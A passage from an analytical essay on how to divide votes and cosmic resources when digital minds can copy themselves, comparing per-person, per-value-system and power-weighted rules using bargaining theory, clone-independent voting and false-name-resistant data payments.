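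Permits are also hard to enforce when making a person takes only a computer. Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to be able to monitor any hardware that could house digital minds, including private computers. To protect privacy, they suggest having a digital mind do the inspection, report any crimes and then discard its memories of everything else. Threats of punishment may not deter copies willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal, so the authorities might have to penalise their creators or obstruct the goal.

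A participant in *Ideas wanted* fears that licensing would lead either to a huge majority of copies without rights or to an illegal underworld, which the government would brutally repress because it would have to give full rights to every copy it found. Conserved claims would weaken the motive for repression, since a newly discovered copy would share its maker's claim and nobody else would lose voting power.

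With bonds, creators can make as many copies as they can pay for. Vallentyne's argument about procreation supports charging them. If creators owed nothing to others, a single creator could produce millions of clones with lives barely worth living, and a society committed to equality would impoverish itself trying to help the clones. Vallentyne concludes that creators must cover the costs that their offspring impose on others in this way.

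One objection is that this would be hardest on the poor. Vallentyne answers that people who began with a fair share and became poor through their own choices have no special complaint, while those who began with less are entitled to compensation that takes this burden into account. This answer works only to the extent that poor people actually receive that compensation.

A bond that covers a digital mind's living costs does little to protect elections. At a real return of 2% a year, a creator would have to set aside 50 years of those costs to support the mind indefinitely. At Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical ratio, that is what it costs to keep one human alive for five months, which is cheap for a permanent extra vote. A government could raise the bond to at least the expected gain from a vote, the condition behind Wagman and Conitzer's rules, but then only the rich could afford to create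 anyone. It could instead base the bond on living costs and make copies share their creator's vote.

Even then, Bostrom and Shulman would regulate the creation of minds for the new minds' sake, because profit-seeking firms might create them without caring whether their lives went well. They also doubt that consent is enough protection. If employers want compliant workers, an unusually compliant mind could agree to copy itself until its copies formed an enormous exploited underclass.

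## Persons or value systems as the unit of cosmic division

Conserved claims determine how a person and their copies divide a share, but not who should receive the shares initially. Most proposals for dividing the reachable universe give them to persons. Others give them to value systems, weighted by power or number of supporters. Giving every value system one share, however many people hold it, would remove the gain from copying, but people could then gain shares by splitting into more value systems.

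### What existing proposals count

Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum levels for humanity's part in a good future, and think the case for each is weaker than for the one before. First, everybody should have access to a fantastically good life. Second, everybody should have at least a quadrillionth (about 2 million stars) of the resources in the accessible universe. Third, present humanity should control a significant fraction of those resources, such as 10%, with a broad distribution.

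Guaranteeing each of eight billion humans a quadrillionth of the total would use up less than a hundred-thousandth of it. But if "everybody" includes digital minds, fast copying would exhaust the guarantee just as it would exhaust an equal basic income. After 50 doublings, the copies of a single mind would have a right to more than the whole universe. The 10% doesn't have this problem, because a mind created later is not part of present humanity. Bostrom and Shulman also consider including past generations, whose number is also fixed, as equal beneficiaries.

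AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In its epilogue, people hold claims on space and may sell them. A commenter on *AI 2040* puts each person's claim at about a ten-billionth of the total, or two galaxies. *If stars were given out today* divides the stars by present wealth instead, and calculates that each dollar would bring its owner about 4.4 million stars. The 39.5% of people who have less than $10,000 each would together get 0.5% of the stars.

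In the main example of *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by the research group Forethought, a million people each own a galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a flourishing one, so people acting alone all choose simulations. But if everyone switches, there are a million flourishing galaxies, which each person values a thousand times as much as the one galaxy they gave up. Each person would still prefer to keep their own simulations while the others switch. Forethought thinks a government that taxes people for goods they vote for could solve this. Voluntary contracts might not, since people could avoid contributing, even by modifying themselves to stop valuing the shared good.

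Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss trade between moral views in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being in the universe as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other accessible galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. The initial shares hardly matter here, because the majority can sell galaxies it has little use for.

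They matter much more between people with linear preferences, for whom every extra galaxy is worth as much as the last. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences. If N is 1,000 and the people with linear preferences divide the distant galaxies per head, the altruists get 1%, or about 200 million galaxies.

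*Stratified Utopia* treats values as the parties to the division, even when one person holds several. "Mundane" values, such as raising children or having friends, get the resources near Earth, and "exotic" values, such as maximising total well-being, get the distant galaxies. Each side might get 99% of what it wants, even though one side gets 99% of the stars. The essay gives this outcome a probability of about 5%. It could come about through trade, war, bargaining or the decision of a single ruler, so each value's initial weight might depend on its supporters' wealth, armies or bargaining power, or on the ruler's preferences.

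Another possibility is to carry out humanity's extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky's version starts from all humans, but predicts that starting from the commenter's own brain alone would give the same answer. If so, the number of people doesn't matter. If people would still disagree after extrapolation, somebody has to decide how much weight each of them gets.

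### Bargaining by power

Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* imagines an economy in which each egoist is a separate individual, because each wants resources for a different person, while all the negative utilitarians, who want to reduce suffering, form a single individual. But such an individual is very large, and its share depends on its power. Tomasik considers this unavoidable, since a faction that expects to win more by fighting will not accept less. He also mentions Adrian Hutter's suggestion to weight each value by the number of people who hold it, which would reward copying just as dividing resources per head does.

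An appendix works out a bargain between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature as it is, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it. Winning everything is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth 0. If the welfarists have a 20% chance of winning a fight, they will refuse any deal worth less than 20 to them, and the ecologists will refuse anything below 80. Both can gain from a compromise because the ecologists care more about some species than others. In Tomasik's illustration, if the welfarists get w, the ecologists can get 100 − w²/100. The Nash bargaining solution chooses the compromise with the highest product of the two gains:

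(w − 20) × (20 − w²/100).

The product is highest when the welfarists get about 33 and the ecologists about 89.

Extra names can change this result. Suppose the welfarists enter as two factions with the same goals and half of the power each. A victory for either would satisfy both, so each still refuses anything below 20. But the welfarists' gain now appears twice in the product, which moves the best compromise to about 37 for them and 86 for the ecologists. As the number of factions grows, the welfarists approach 44.7, where the ecologists would do just as well by fighting. If neither side had anything to fall back on and both valued the resource linearly, k identical factions would together get k/(k + 1) of the resource against a single opponent, as with false names.

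The number of agents who hold a value also matters in evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein have studied. There may be many agents beyond your reach who make decisions much as you do. If you spend a dollar on something only you value, that is evidence that they will spend theirs on things only they value, which does you no good unless they are exact copies of you. If you spend it on something you all value, their spending benefits you too. As Forethought explains, the advantage of the shared good depends on the number of correlated agents who value it divided by the number who share your private goal, with each agent weighted by the strength of the correlation. At a ratio of 1,000, a shared good is worth funding if you value it more than a thousandth as much as your private one.

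In this calculation, a value with more holders gets more weight because each holder contributes resources. A million copies sharing one budget would contribute no more than the original could.

### From use to entitlement

Suppose ten people are total utilitarians and one rival has a different impartial value. An impartial value doesn't depend on who owns the resources, so a galaxy given to any of the ten serves all of them. An eleventh utilitarian would add no new use for galaxies, because the ten already want as many as possible for the same purpose. If people should receive resources for what they can do with them, adding the eleventh should not increase the group's share. By the same reasoning, the other nine add nothing to the first utilitarian's share, so the utilitarians should get one share and the rival another.

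A galaxy plausibly serves every holder of a value system when their values really are identical. But even two classical utilitarians may disagree about which experiences are best, or which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that a future close to ideal for one could then lose most of its value for the other. Many people also want some resources for their own projects, and for them a galaxy given to somebody else is not a full substitute.

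People with selfish goals do add new uses. Tomasik's egoists may each want only one immortal copy of themselves, with a few backups, but each wants a different one. The argument therefore gives every egoist a separate share, but gives each impartial value only one share, however many people hold it. With seven billion egoists and a billion people who share one impartial value, equal shares would give that value about three galaxies, the same as a single egoist, while division per head would give it 2.5 billion. An egoist who converted to the shared value would give up about three galaxies and add almost nothing to that value's share. Egoists who needed only a little might trade away their distant galaxies for little in return, but the people with the impartial value would have only about three galaxies between them to offer.

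Even where extra holders add no new use, it follows at most that a group's share should not depend on its size. Equal shares for every value system would meet that condition, but so would always giving one value system 1% and the other 99%. People also don't usually lose an entitlement because somebody else would use it the same way. If two sisters and a brother inherit equal parts of an estate, and both sisters plan to give their money to the same hospital, the brother cannot demand half the estate on the grounds that there are only two uses for it.

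A better argument is based on how much of the universe is used as each person wishes. In the example with ten utilitarians and one rival, dividing the universe per person means that 10/11 of it is used as each utilitarian wishes and 1/11 as the rival wishes. If each value system gets half, then half is used as each of the eleven people wishes. Giving value systems equal shares can therefore be a way of treating *persons* equally.

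But this equality reduces the total. If we add up the fraction of the universe used as each of the eleven people wishes, we get 5.5 with an even split, about 9.2 with division per head, and 10 if the utilitarians get everything. Maximizing the total means giving everything to the majority. That rule would reward copying most of all, since a principal with enough copies to outnumber everyone else would get the whole universe.

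### Why persons might still be the unit

A person can be wronged, agree to a division and be compensated for a bad one, but a value system such as total utilitarianism cannot. If total utilitarianism gets nothing, the people who hold it are the ones with a complaint, and eleven people of equal standing seem to have eleven claims. Someone who prefers dividing among value systems can accept that only persons have claims and reply that the even split in the example satisfies all eleven equally. This reply is less convincing when people's goals are partly selfish, because a person may then get much less from a resource that others control.

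Giving value systems equal shares would also ignore how many people hold each one. If there were 1,000 value systems, a religion with two billion followers and a view with one supporter would each get 20 million galaxies. Bostrom and Shulman's guarantee of a quadrillionth of the universe for each person could be set aside first. It would use very little of the universe and make every follower rich by present standards, but it would do little to change the two billion followers' influence over the rest.

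One commenter on *AI 2040* has the opposite worry, that giving each person an equal claim would hand large fractions of the universe to religious populations. Another replies that an agreement to tolerate each other's religions has worked better than most alternatives. The first commenter objects to what those populations believe, so dividing by value system would hardly help. It would only move galaxies from popular beliefs to obscure ones, some of which may be worse.

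Dividing a resource equally among value systems also penalises people with similar views for settling their differences. Suppose ten people have ten value systems, so each gets a tenth, and two of them want nearly the same thing. Together, those two see 2/10 of the resource used almost exactly as they wish. If they settle their last disagreement, only nine value systems remain, and the two get 1/9 between them. Converting someone with opposing values still helps slightly, because it raises the value system's share from 1/10 to 1/9, but equal division among people would double that share to 2/10.

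Dividing resources equally among value systems also rewards groups for splitting. If ten utilitarians split into ten sects over which experiences are best, they get 10/11 of the resource against a single rival instead of 1/2. They gain from this as long as each sect still values what the others do with their shares. The split doesn't require anyone to copy a mind or lie. *Convergence and Compromise* lists many details on which honest people could differ. This reward could also do harm by discouraging people from changing their minds. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* suggests that people reflect better when they argue with equals who disagree with them.

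Separating values from the people who hold them can also prevent useful trades. In Forethought's example with a million galaxies, a million owners each have a private goal, their own simulations, and all share the goal of creating flourishing civilisations. If each goal had its own delegate and got an equal share, flourishing civilisations would get about one galaxy. The delegates for the private goals would have no reason to give up their galaxies, because each would care only about one person's simulations. The owners would agree to switch their galaxies to flourishing civilisations, because each values both goods and would end up about a thousand times better off by their own standards.

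### When nobody knows which values are right

Uncertainty about values gives some support to counting value systems. If the right view has only eight supporters among eight billion people, dividing resources per person gives it 20 galaxies, while an equal share among 1,000 value systems gives it 20 million. Some views can also be satisfied with very few resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend giving these views a small fraction of all resources, because this could achieve a nearly ideal future by the standards of many of them.

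*The value of moral diversity* models how a rare view might do when people bid for space. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with diverse flourishing beings, "rivals" want the same distant galaxies for something incompatible, and everyone else cares mainly about the Milky Way. If B bodhisattvas and R rivals have equal resources on average, the bodhisattvas get

B/(R + B)

of the available value. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a million people with power would include about 100 of each, and the bodhisattvas would get half. If the rivals then made 300 copies with full shares, the bodhisattvas would get only a fifth.

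Giving each value system an equal share would stop copies from reducing the bodhisattvas' share, but variety among their rivals' values could still reduce it. Some rivals might want untouched space, others human-like minds, and others a different kind of flourishing. If the rivals held nine different value systems between them, the bodhisattvas would get a tenth of the resources, even if they outnumbered all the rivals combined.

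The number of supporters a moral view has may also be evidence that it is right. If billions of people reached the view independently, that is some reason to take it more seriously than a view with one supporter. A billion copies of one mind provide much less evidence, since they would probably repeat the same mistakes. Moral uncertainty is therefore a reason to discount copies, and this reason doesn't apply in the same way to separate people who agree.

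One could also divide resources by credence, the probability one assigns to each theory. *Stratified Utopia* contrasts such compromises with "My Favorite Theory", which follows only the theory that seems most likely. With 51% credence in exotic values and 49% in mundane ones, My Favorite Theory gives exotic values everything. But if one counts two versions of the exotic values separately, at 26% and 25%, mundane values win. Division in proportion to credence avoids this, because the two versions still get 51% between them. Splitting a theory does not increase its total credence, so credence works like a claim. Agreeing on the credences is difficult, however, because supporters of each theory are likely to give their own a high one.

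### Copies, schisms and fixed dates

The table below assumes that copies count as persons wherever a rule counts persons.

| Rule | What it counts | Gain from new copies? | Gain from schism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Shulman's quadrillionth | Each person | Yes | No |
| Bostrom and Shulman's 10% | Present humanity as a group | No | No |
| Forethought's galaxy owners | Each owner | Yes, if copies get galaxies too | No |
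| Hutter's weights | Supporters of each value | Yes | No |
| Tomasik's Nash bargain | Factions and their power | Only if they bargain as separate factions | Yes, up to a limit |
| Equal shares for value systems | Each value system | No | Yes |
| Stars in proportion to wealth | Dollars on a fixed date | No | No |
| Equal claims issued once | Persons alive on a fixed date | No | No |

The table has no separate row for trade under *Convergence and Compromise* or *Stratified Utopia* because such trade starts from the holdings the parties already have, and is as easy to exploit as the rule that created those holdings.

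A fixed date stops people from gaining through later copies or schisms, but it encourages them to acquire as much as they can beforehand. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* warns that if people expect to keep forever whatever they own when advanced AI arrives, they will take reckless bets and oppose safety measures that delay their reward. Giving every living person an equal claim would remove the reason to accumulate wealth beforehand, but only until people could sell their claims. The essay compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade.

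The essay would therefore ban the sale or lease of personal shares in space. A strict ban would also prevent the exchange in which most people keep the Milky Way and a minority takes the distant galaxies. That exchange is one of the main reasons to think people with different values could all be satisfied with their shares.

Any fixed division also needs enforcement for as long as it lasts. *On owning galaxies* doubts that a superintelligent AI would hand the universe to humans, whatever property rights they hold. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce those rights on arrival, since distant authorities could not punish violations afterwards.

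Another option is to fix only part of the division now. *Contra AI 2040* reports a suggestion in the scenario's supplement to distribute 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. This would give people born later a chance to receive something, and by Ord's estimate such delays would put very few galaxies out of reach. But as one commenter points out, people could clone themselves between rounds.

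The essay's reply is that clones could count as one entity, and that forcing other offspring to share one's values would violate their rights. This doesn't cover people who adopt the same values willingly. If they also counted as one entity, the later rounds would divide resources by value system, and people could gain by disagreeing.

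## How a group's share depends on its size

A value system can gain by copying its members if shares are equal per person, or by splitting if shares are equal per value system. A compromise could give larger groups more, but less than in proportion to their size. Economists who study bargaining between groups have described a family of rules that includes these compromises, with equal shares per group at one end and equal shares per person further along. Every rule in the family rewards growth or splitting, and the compromises reward both.

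### Nash bargaining with extra representatives

Tomasik's deal between deep ecologists and animal welfarists used a solution that John Nash published in 1950. Nash's bargaining problem consists of a set of outcomes the parties could agree on and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. A party's gain from an outcome is its payoff minus its disagreement payoff, and the solution picks the outcome with the highest product of gains (Ray and Vohra 2025).

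Nash derived this product from four axioms. The outcome must be Pareto-efficient, and parties in identical positions must get equal utility. Changing the unit or zero point of one party's utility must not change the outcome, so nobody has to compare one party's happiness with another's. Finally, the choice must stay the same if some unchosen outcomes become unavailable.

Suppose A and B divide a resource that each values in proportion to the amount received, and neither gets anything without an agreement. If A's share is x, the product is x(1 − x), which is highest at 1/2. Now let A send k representatives who all want A's share to be as large as possible. The gain x then enters the product k times:

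x^k (1 − x).

The logarithm of this expression is k ln x + ln(1 − x), and it stops rising where k/x = 1/(1 − x). A therefore gets

x = k/(k + 1),

just as it would under equal division per head. The total would be the same if the k representatives were separate people who each kept their own part, because the product of k + 1 shares that add up to 1 is highest when all the shares are equal.

The disagreement point limits how much A can gain by adding representatives. If each side could secure 20% of the resource without a deal, they would bargain over only the remaining 60%, and A would get 20% plus k/(k + 1) of that 60%. A second representative would raise A's share from 50% to 60%, but no number of representatives could raise it above 80%.

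Extra representatives help because Nash's solution requires everyone's consent and gives each party's gain the same weight. This makes some sense for ten separate people, since any of them might refuse a deal that the others like. But ten representatives of one principal would all refuse the same deals, so together they have only one real veto.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

If three people divide a resource by Nash's method, each gets 1/3. If two of them bargain as one party, the pair gets 1/2, or 1/4 each. John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people can do worse as members of a group than on their own. *A group bargaining solution* (Chae and Heidhues, 2004) calls this the joint-bargaining paradox. According to *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005), Chae and Heidhues explain that members who merge exchange several "rights to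 talk" for a single one, which benefits outsiders.

This is the gain from false names in reverse, since a principal who gives up a second name loses what that name had added.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether members can leave. In *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues give the example of countries negotiating over greenhouse gases. Each country is a coalition of local governments that cannot leave and negotiate for themselves. Parties in the European Parliament are freer. They may agree to act as one on some issue, but Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga note in *Bargaining and membership* that supranational groups there usually don't commit their members to a common policy.

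Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga model the decision to leave a group. Suppose three members form a group against one opponent, and any deal needs everybody's consent. The group gets 1/2, so each member gets 1/6. If one member leaves, there are three parties, and the leaver gets 1/3 while the other two still get 1/6 each. If one of those two then leaves, all four get 1/4. The opponent's share has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4, and the three former members together have 3/4, as they would under division per head. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga prove that if members move one at a time, each only when it gains by moving, they never return to an earlier arrangement and always reach one that nobody wants to leave. In this example, they reach it when the group has dissolved.

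Selfish members leave at one another's expense, since the first leaver's share drops from 1/3 to 1/4 when the second one leaves. But if the members have the same goals, each departure benefits them all, because the part of the resource that serves those goals grows from 1/2 to 2/3 and then to 3/4.

Joining together can still benefit parties that have a fallback or deal with different opponents. Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, show that two cable operators who face broadcasters in two separate markets can increase their bargaining power by integrating. But when dividing a single resource requires everyone's consent, their theory implies that forming a group doesn't benefit its members.

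### Equal shares per group

Chae and Heidhues propose a solution that applies Nash's idea both between groups and within them. It maximises the product of everyone's gains, each raised to the power 1/c, where c is the size of that person's group. The exponents within a group therefore add up to 1, whatever its size. If p groups divide a resource of the kind A and B shared, each group gets 1/p of it and each member of a group of c people gets 1/(pc).

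One of their axioms concerns what they call a homogeneous group, whose members are all in the same position. Each member must get what that member would get as a delegate bargaining for the whole group. If ten members face one opponent, and each member gets x while the opponent gets y, then 10x + y = 1. The delegate and the opponent choose the division that maximizes xy, which gives the opponent 1/2 and each member 1/20. If all ten had bargained for themselves, each would have received 1/11.

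The axiom resembles the argument that an eleventh utilitarian adds no new use for galaxies, but it covers many more cases. A group is homogeneous if its members are interchangeable, even if they don't want the same thing. Ten egoists who each want their own galaxy could form such a group, and under the axiom they would get no more than ten utilitarians, although a galaxy for one egoist does nothing for the other nine.

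In *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) prove that Chae and Heidhues's solution is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Three are Nash's conditions on efficiency, units and unavailable outcomes, and the fourth requires that members in the same position within a group get the same. All this depends on the fifth, coalitional symmetry, which requires that groups dividing a fixed sum by unanimous consent get equal totals. Their earlier working paper points out that Nash's original solution satisfies the first four axioms and fails only the fifth. So the two sides can agree on the first four and still disagree about whether to count individuals or groups. Coalitional symmetry can't settle that dispute, because it assumes that groups are what should be counted.

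Some other results also support equal totals. Bergantiños and colleagues show that five solutions for more general games, including two that Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga had introduced, all reduce to this one in pure bargaining. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo study two groups that each need a certain majority of their own members to ratify a deal. They find that a group's total doesn't depend on its size but increases with the majority it requires. A group could therefore get more by adopting a stricter ratification rule, without adding members or names.

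### A right to talk for every member

Vidal-Puga takes "right to talk" literally, as the right to make a proposal. In his model, each group picks a member at random to propose a division. If the other members accept it, it enters a random draw with the other groups' proposals, and everyone outside the group whose proposal is drawn votes on it. If anyone rejects it, the talks start again with probability ρ. With probability 1 − ρ, the proposing group drops out, and each of its members gets only what that member can obtain alone.

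An earlier version of the model gave every group the same chance of winning the draw. The new version makes a group's chance proportional to its size, so members keep their right to talk when they join.

With two groups and nothing to gain without a deal, the chance of proposing determines the outcome exactly. Suppose a group wins the draw with probability q and expects an average share of V. When it proposes, it needs to offer the others only what they would expect after a rejection, ρ(1 − V), and it keeps the rest. When the others propose, it gets ρV. Its average share is therefore

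V = q[1 − ρ(1 − V)] + (1 − q)ρV,

which simplifies to V = q. A group of ten with a single opponent gets 1/2 if each group has the same chance to propose, and 10/11 if each member does.

Vidal-Puga applies the new model to an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis, in which two players can get 2 as a pair, a third can get 2.69 alone, and all three together can get 5.19. If the two bargain separately, they can expect about 2.27 between them. A deal among all three adds 0.5 to what the pair and the third player can get without it. If the pair counts once, it gets half of this surplus, for a total of 2.25, which is slightly less than the two would expect from bargaining separately. If the pair counts twice, it gets two thirds of the surplus, for a total of 2.33. In the version published in 2012, Vidal-Puga shows that the paradox disappears in all convex games, where a newcomer adds at least as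 much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

This repair rewards members who contribute nothing. Suppose A and B can produce something worth 1 if both agree, so each expects 1/2. A then recruits C, who adds nothing to any group. By Vidal-Puga's formula, A and C together get 2/3, of which A keeps 7/12 and C gets 1/12, while B drops to 1/3. C's share looks very much like a hired delegate's fee. Vidal-Puga accepts this and argues that players who contribute nothing may still have bargaining power. If each group counted once, C would get nothing and A would still get 1/2, so A would have no reason to recruit anybody. But A would then gain by splitting into two parties whose consent was needed separately, since each of the two would get 1/3.

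### Exponents between zero and one

The two ways of counting belong to one family. Chae and Moulin (2010), in *Bargaining among groups*, model bargaining in which the parties are groups of different sizes, and ask which solutions satisfy a consistency axiom together with a few invariance and monotonicity properties. They find that each solution has a constant a, which is at least 0, such that the bargaining power of a group of c members is proportional to

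c^a.

When everyone values a resource in proportion to the amount they receive and no one has anything to fall back on, each group's share depends on its head count, c. The share is the group's c^a divided by the sum of c^a over all groups. At a = 0, all groups get the same share, as in Chae and Heidhues's solution. At a = 1, shares are proportional to head counts. At a = 1/2, they are proportional to the square root of the head count, so a group needs four times as many members as another group to get twice as much.

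A short argument shows why a power of c is a natural form. Let w(c) be the weight of a group of c members, with w(1) = 1. Suppose a larger group never has less weight than a smaller one, and suppose that multiplying the size of every group by the same number leaves the division unchanged, so that it doesn't matter whether one counts people or households of four. A group of c then outweighs a single person by the same factor as a group of mc outweighs a group of m. Hence

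w(mc) = w(m) × w(c),

and the only functions that satisfy this without ever decreasing are the powers c^a with a of at least 0.

An exponent between 0 and 1 is attractive as a compromise between equal shares per value system and division per head. In the earlier example of a religion with two billion followers and a view with one supporter, equal shares give both the same amount, while division per head gives the religion two billion times as much. With a = 1/2 the religion gets about 45,000 times as much, which some people may find reasonable.

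The exponent also determines when the joint-bargaining paradox occurs. Each member's part of the group's power is c^a/c, or c^(a − 1). If a is below 1, this shrinks as the group grows, so people lose by merging. If a is 1, merging makes no difference, and if a is above 1, they gain.

### Why no exponent prevents both manipulations

The formula has a simple consequence for false names. What follows is a derivation from it, not a published theorem.

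Suppose a group of c members splits into two equal groups. Each half has a weight of (c/2)^a, so the total weight changes from c^a to

2 × (c/2)^a = 2^(1 − a) × c^a.

When a is below 1, the factor 2^(1 − a) is greater than 1, so schism increases a group's total weight. This also increases its total share, as long as the other groups stay as they are. More generally, splitting into m equal groups multiplies the total weight by m^(1 − a).

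Now suppose the group stays together but grows to k times its size. Its weight increases by a factor of k^a, which is greater than 1 whenever a is above 0. Schism is unprofitable only if a is at least 1, and growth only if a is 0 or less. No exponent satisfies both conditions, and any exponent strictly between 0 and 1 violates both.

A different formula wouldn't remove both the incentive to add members and the incentive to separate. Suppose a rule divides the whole resource among groups in proportion to a positive weight w(c), where c is the group's size. If a lone member must not gain by adding a second, w(2) can't exceed w(1). If a group of two must not gain by separating, w(2) must be at least 2w(1). Both conditions can't hold when w(1) is positive. This argument doesn't apply to Mechanism 1, the cake-cutting rule that halves every share for each extra name, because that rule doesn't hand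 out the whole resource.

Take a group of 900 and a group of 100. The table gives the large group's share in three cases.

| Exponent | Groups of 900 and 100 | Large group splits into nine | Small group grows to 900 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| a = 1/2 | 75% | 90% | 50% |
| a = 0 | 50% | 90% | 50% |

At a = 1/2 the weights are 30 and 10, so the large group gets 75%. If it splits into nine groups of 100, it has nine of the ten equal groups and gets 90% whatever the exponent. The small group can reach 50% by adding 800 members if a is 1 or 1/2. At a = 0 it already has 50% and gains nothing by growing.

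The small group could also split. At a = 1/2, if its 100 members registered as 100 groups of one while the large group stayed together, the weights would be 100 against 30, and the small group would get 77%. The large group's best reply would be to split into 900 groups of one, which would bring its share back to 90%. For any exponent below 1, a group's total weight is highest when every member registers separately. If both groups can split freely, they therefore end up with equal shares per head, whichever exponent below 1 was chosen.

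Copying then pays as well, even at a = 0, because each copy can register as a new group.

### Fixing the head count or the list of groups

Even a small positive exponent may not deter digital minds from copying themselves. To double its weight, a group has to multiply its membership by 2^(1/a), which is 1,024 at a = 0.1. That would deter a political party that has to persuade people one at a time. But 1,024 is only ten doublings, which would take ten days in Shulman and Bostrom's example, where the population of digital minds doubles every day. Splitting into two equal groups would be easier still, and at a = 0.1 it would raise the members' combined weight by 87%.

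So either the head count or the list of groups has to be fixed from outside. If the head count is fixed, for instance because copies have to share their original's claim, then a = 1 is the safe exponent, for the same reason that the proportional rule is safe for claims. A value system's share then depends on how many original claims its supporters hold.

If the list of groups is fixed, a = 0 is safe because adding copies doesn't change a group's share. But someone has to decide which representatives share a value system, and has to keep groups from registering their factions as new groups. In the example with 900 and 100 members, recognising one split in the large group would raise its total share from 1/2 to 2/3. If the two groups were dividing the 20 billion reachable galaxies, the large group would gain more than three billion of them.

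People who prefer a compromise such as a = 1/2 because it seems fairer would have to fix both the head count and the list of groups. If only the head count were fixed, the large group could raise its share from 75% to 90% by splitting. If only the list of groups were fixed, the small group could raise its share from 25% to 50% by copying its members until it had 900. If the large group then grew to 8,100, the small group would be back at 25%, with nine times as many members as it had at the start.

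## Merging copies into clusters before dividing

An organiser can also draw up the list of groups by comparing the representatives. A *cluster* is a set of representatives that a rule treats as one participant. The organiser puts copies in the same cluster, divides the resource among the clusters, and then divides each cluster's share among its members. If the clusters are right, a thousand copies get no more in total than one would.

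### Copied candidates

The idea first appeared in the theory of elections. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

Suppose all of Charlotte's voters ranked Michelle second, and all of Michelle's voters ranked Charlotte second. Plurality voting counts only first choices, so Tideman wins. The alternative vote repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and passes each of those votes to the voter's next choice. Here it eliminates Charlotte, her 11 votes go to Michelle, and Michelle wins by 23 to 13, as she would have if Charlotte had never stood.

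Tideman calls a set of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the set, or whether any particular outsider wins. The alternative vote meets this condition because an eliminated clone's votes go to another clone as long as one remains.

Under some rules, clones help each other instead of splitting the vote. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked lower on each ballot. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives an example with 100 voters, where X beats Y by 62 points to 38. If Y's party adds a second candidate whom everyone ranks just below Y, Y wins by 138 points to X's 124. The paper proves that enough clones can overturn any Borda victory if at least one voter prefers the loser to the winner.

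Independence of clones doesn't ensure that the most popular clone wins. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which nine of twelve voters prefer one clone to the other, but the alternative vote eliminates the preferred clone first and elects the other. A stricter condition, composition consistency, requires a voting rule to give the same result as merging each set of clones into a single candidate, applying the rule to the merged candidates, and then applying it again within the winning set. The paper also shows how to convert any voting rule that treats candidates alike into one that meets this condition.

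These results protect elections against copied candidates but not copied voters. If each of Tideman's 13 supporters had voted twice, he would have beaten Michelle by 26 to 23 even under the alternative vote. In an election, the voters' rankings also show which candidates are clones, but when representatives divide a resource among themselves, there may be no separate voters to rank them.

### Paying for data by the account

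Markets for training data face a problem closer to dividing a resource. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) study how to pay providers whose data jointly trained a machine-learning model. A provider can split its data among several accounts or submit the same data more than once.

One common way to set the payments is the Shapley value. Each contributor receives the value they would add if everyone joined one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. Suppose A has a collection of English sentences and B has their French translations. Together the two collections are worth 1, and neither is worth anything alone. Whoever joins second adds the whole value, so A and B each get 1/2.

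Now A splits its data between two accounts, and the model works only with the data from all three accounts. Each account joins last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3, and A gets 2/3. A can also gain by copying data. If A and B hold the same valuable fact, whoever joins first adds the whole value. With one account each, they get 1/2 each, but A gets 2/3 if it submits the fact from two accounts.

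If n providers are all indispensable and one of them splits into k accounts that are also all indispensable, its share rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). Splitting therefore multiplies its payment by

nk/(n + k − 1).

If one of ten providers splits into ten accounts, its payment becomes 5.3 times as large. Division per head would give the same shares. But splitting gains nothing when the value of each part doesn't depend on the others, because each part then earns what it is worth.

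Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues had already shown in *Coalitional games in open anonymous environments* (2005) that the Shapley value is vulnerable to false names, and Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues proposed a version modified for settings where false names are possible in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (2008). Burnat and Davidson use the example with A and B to prove that no false-name-proof payment rule can give every account exactly its Shapley value. This holds even if adding data never lowers the value and every combination of data is worth either 0 or 1.

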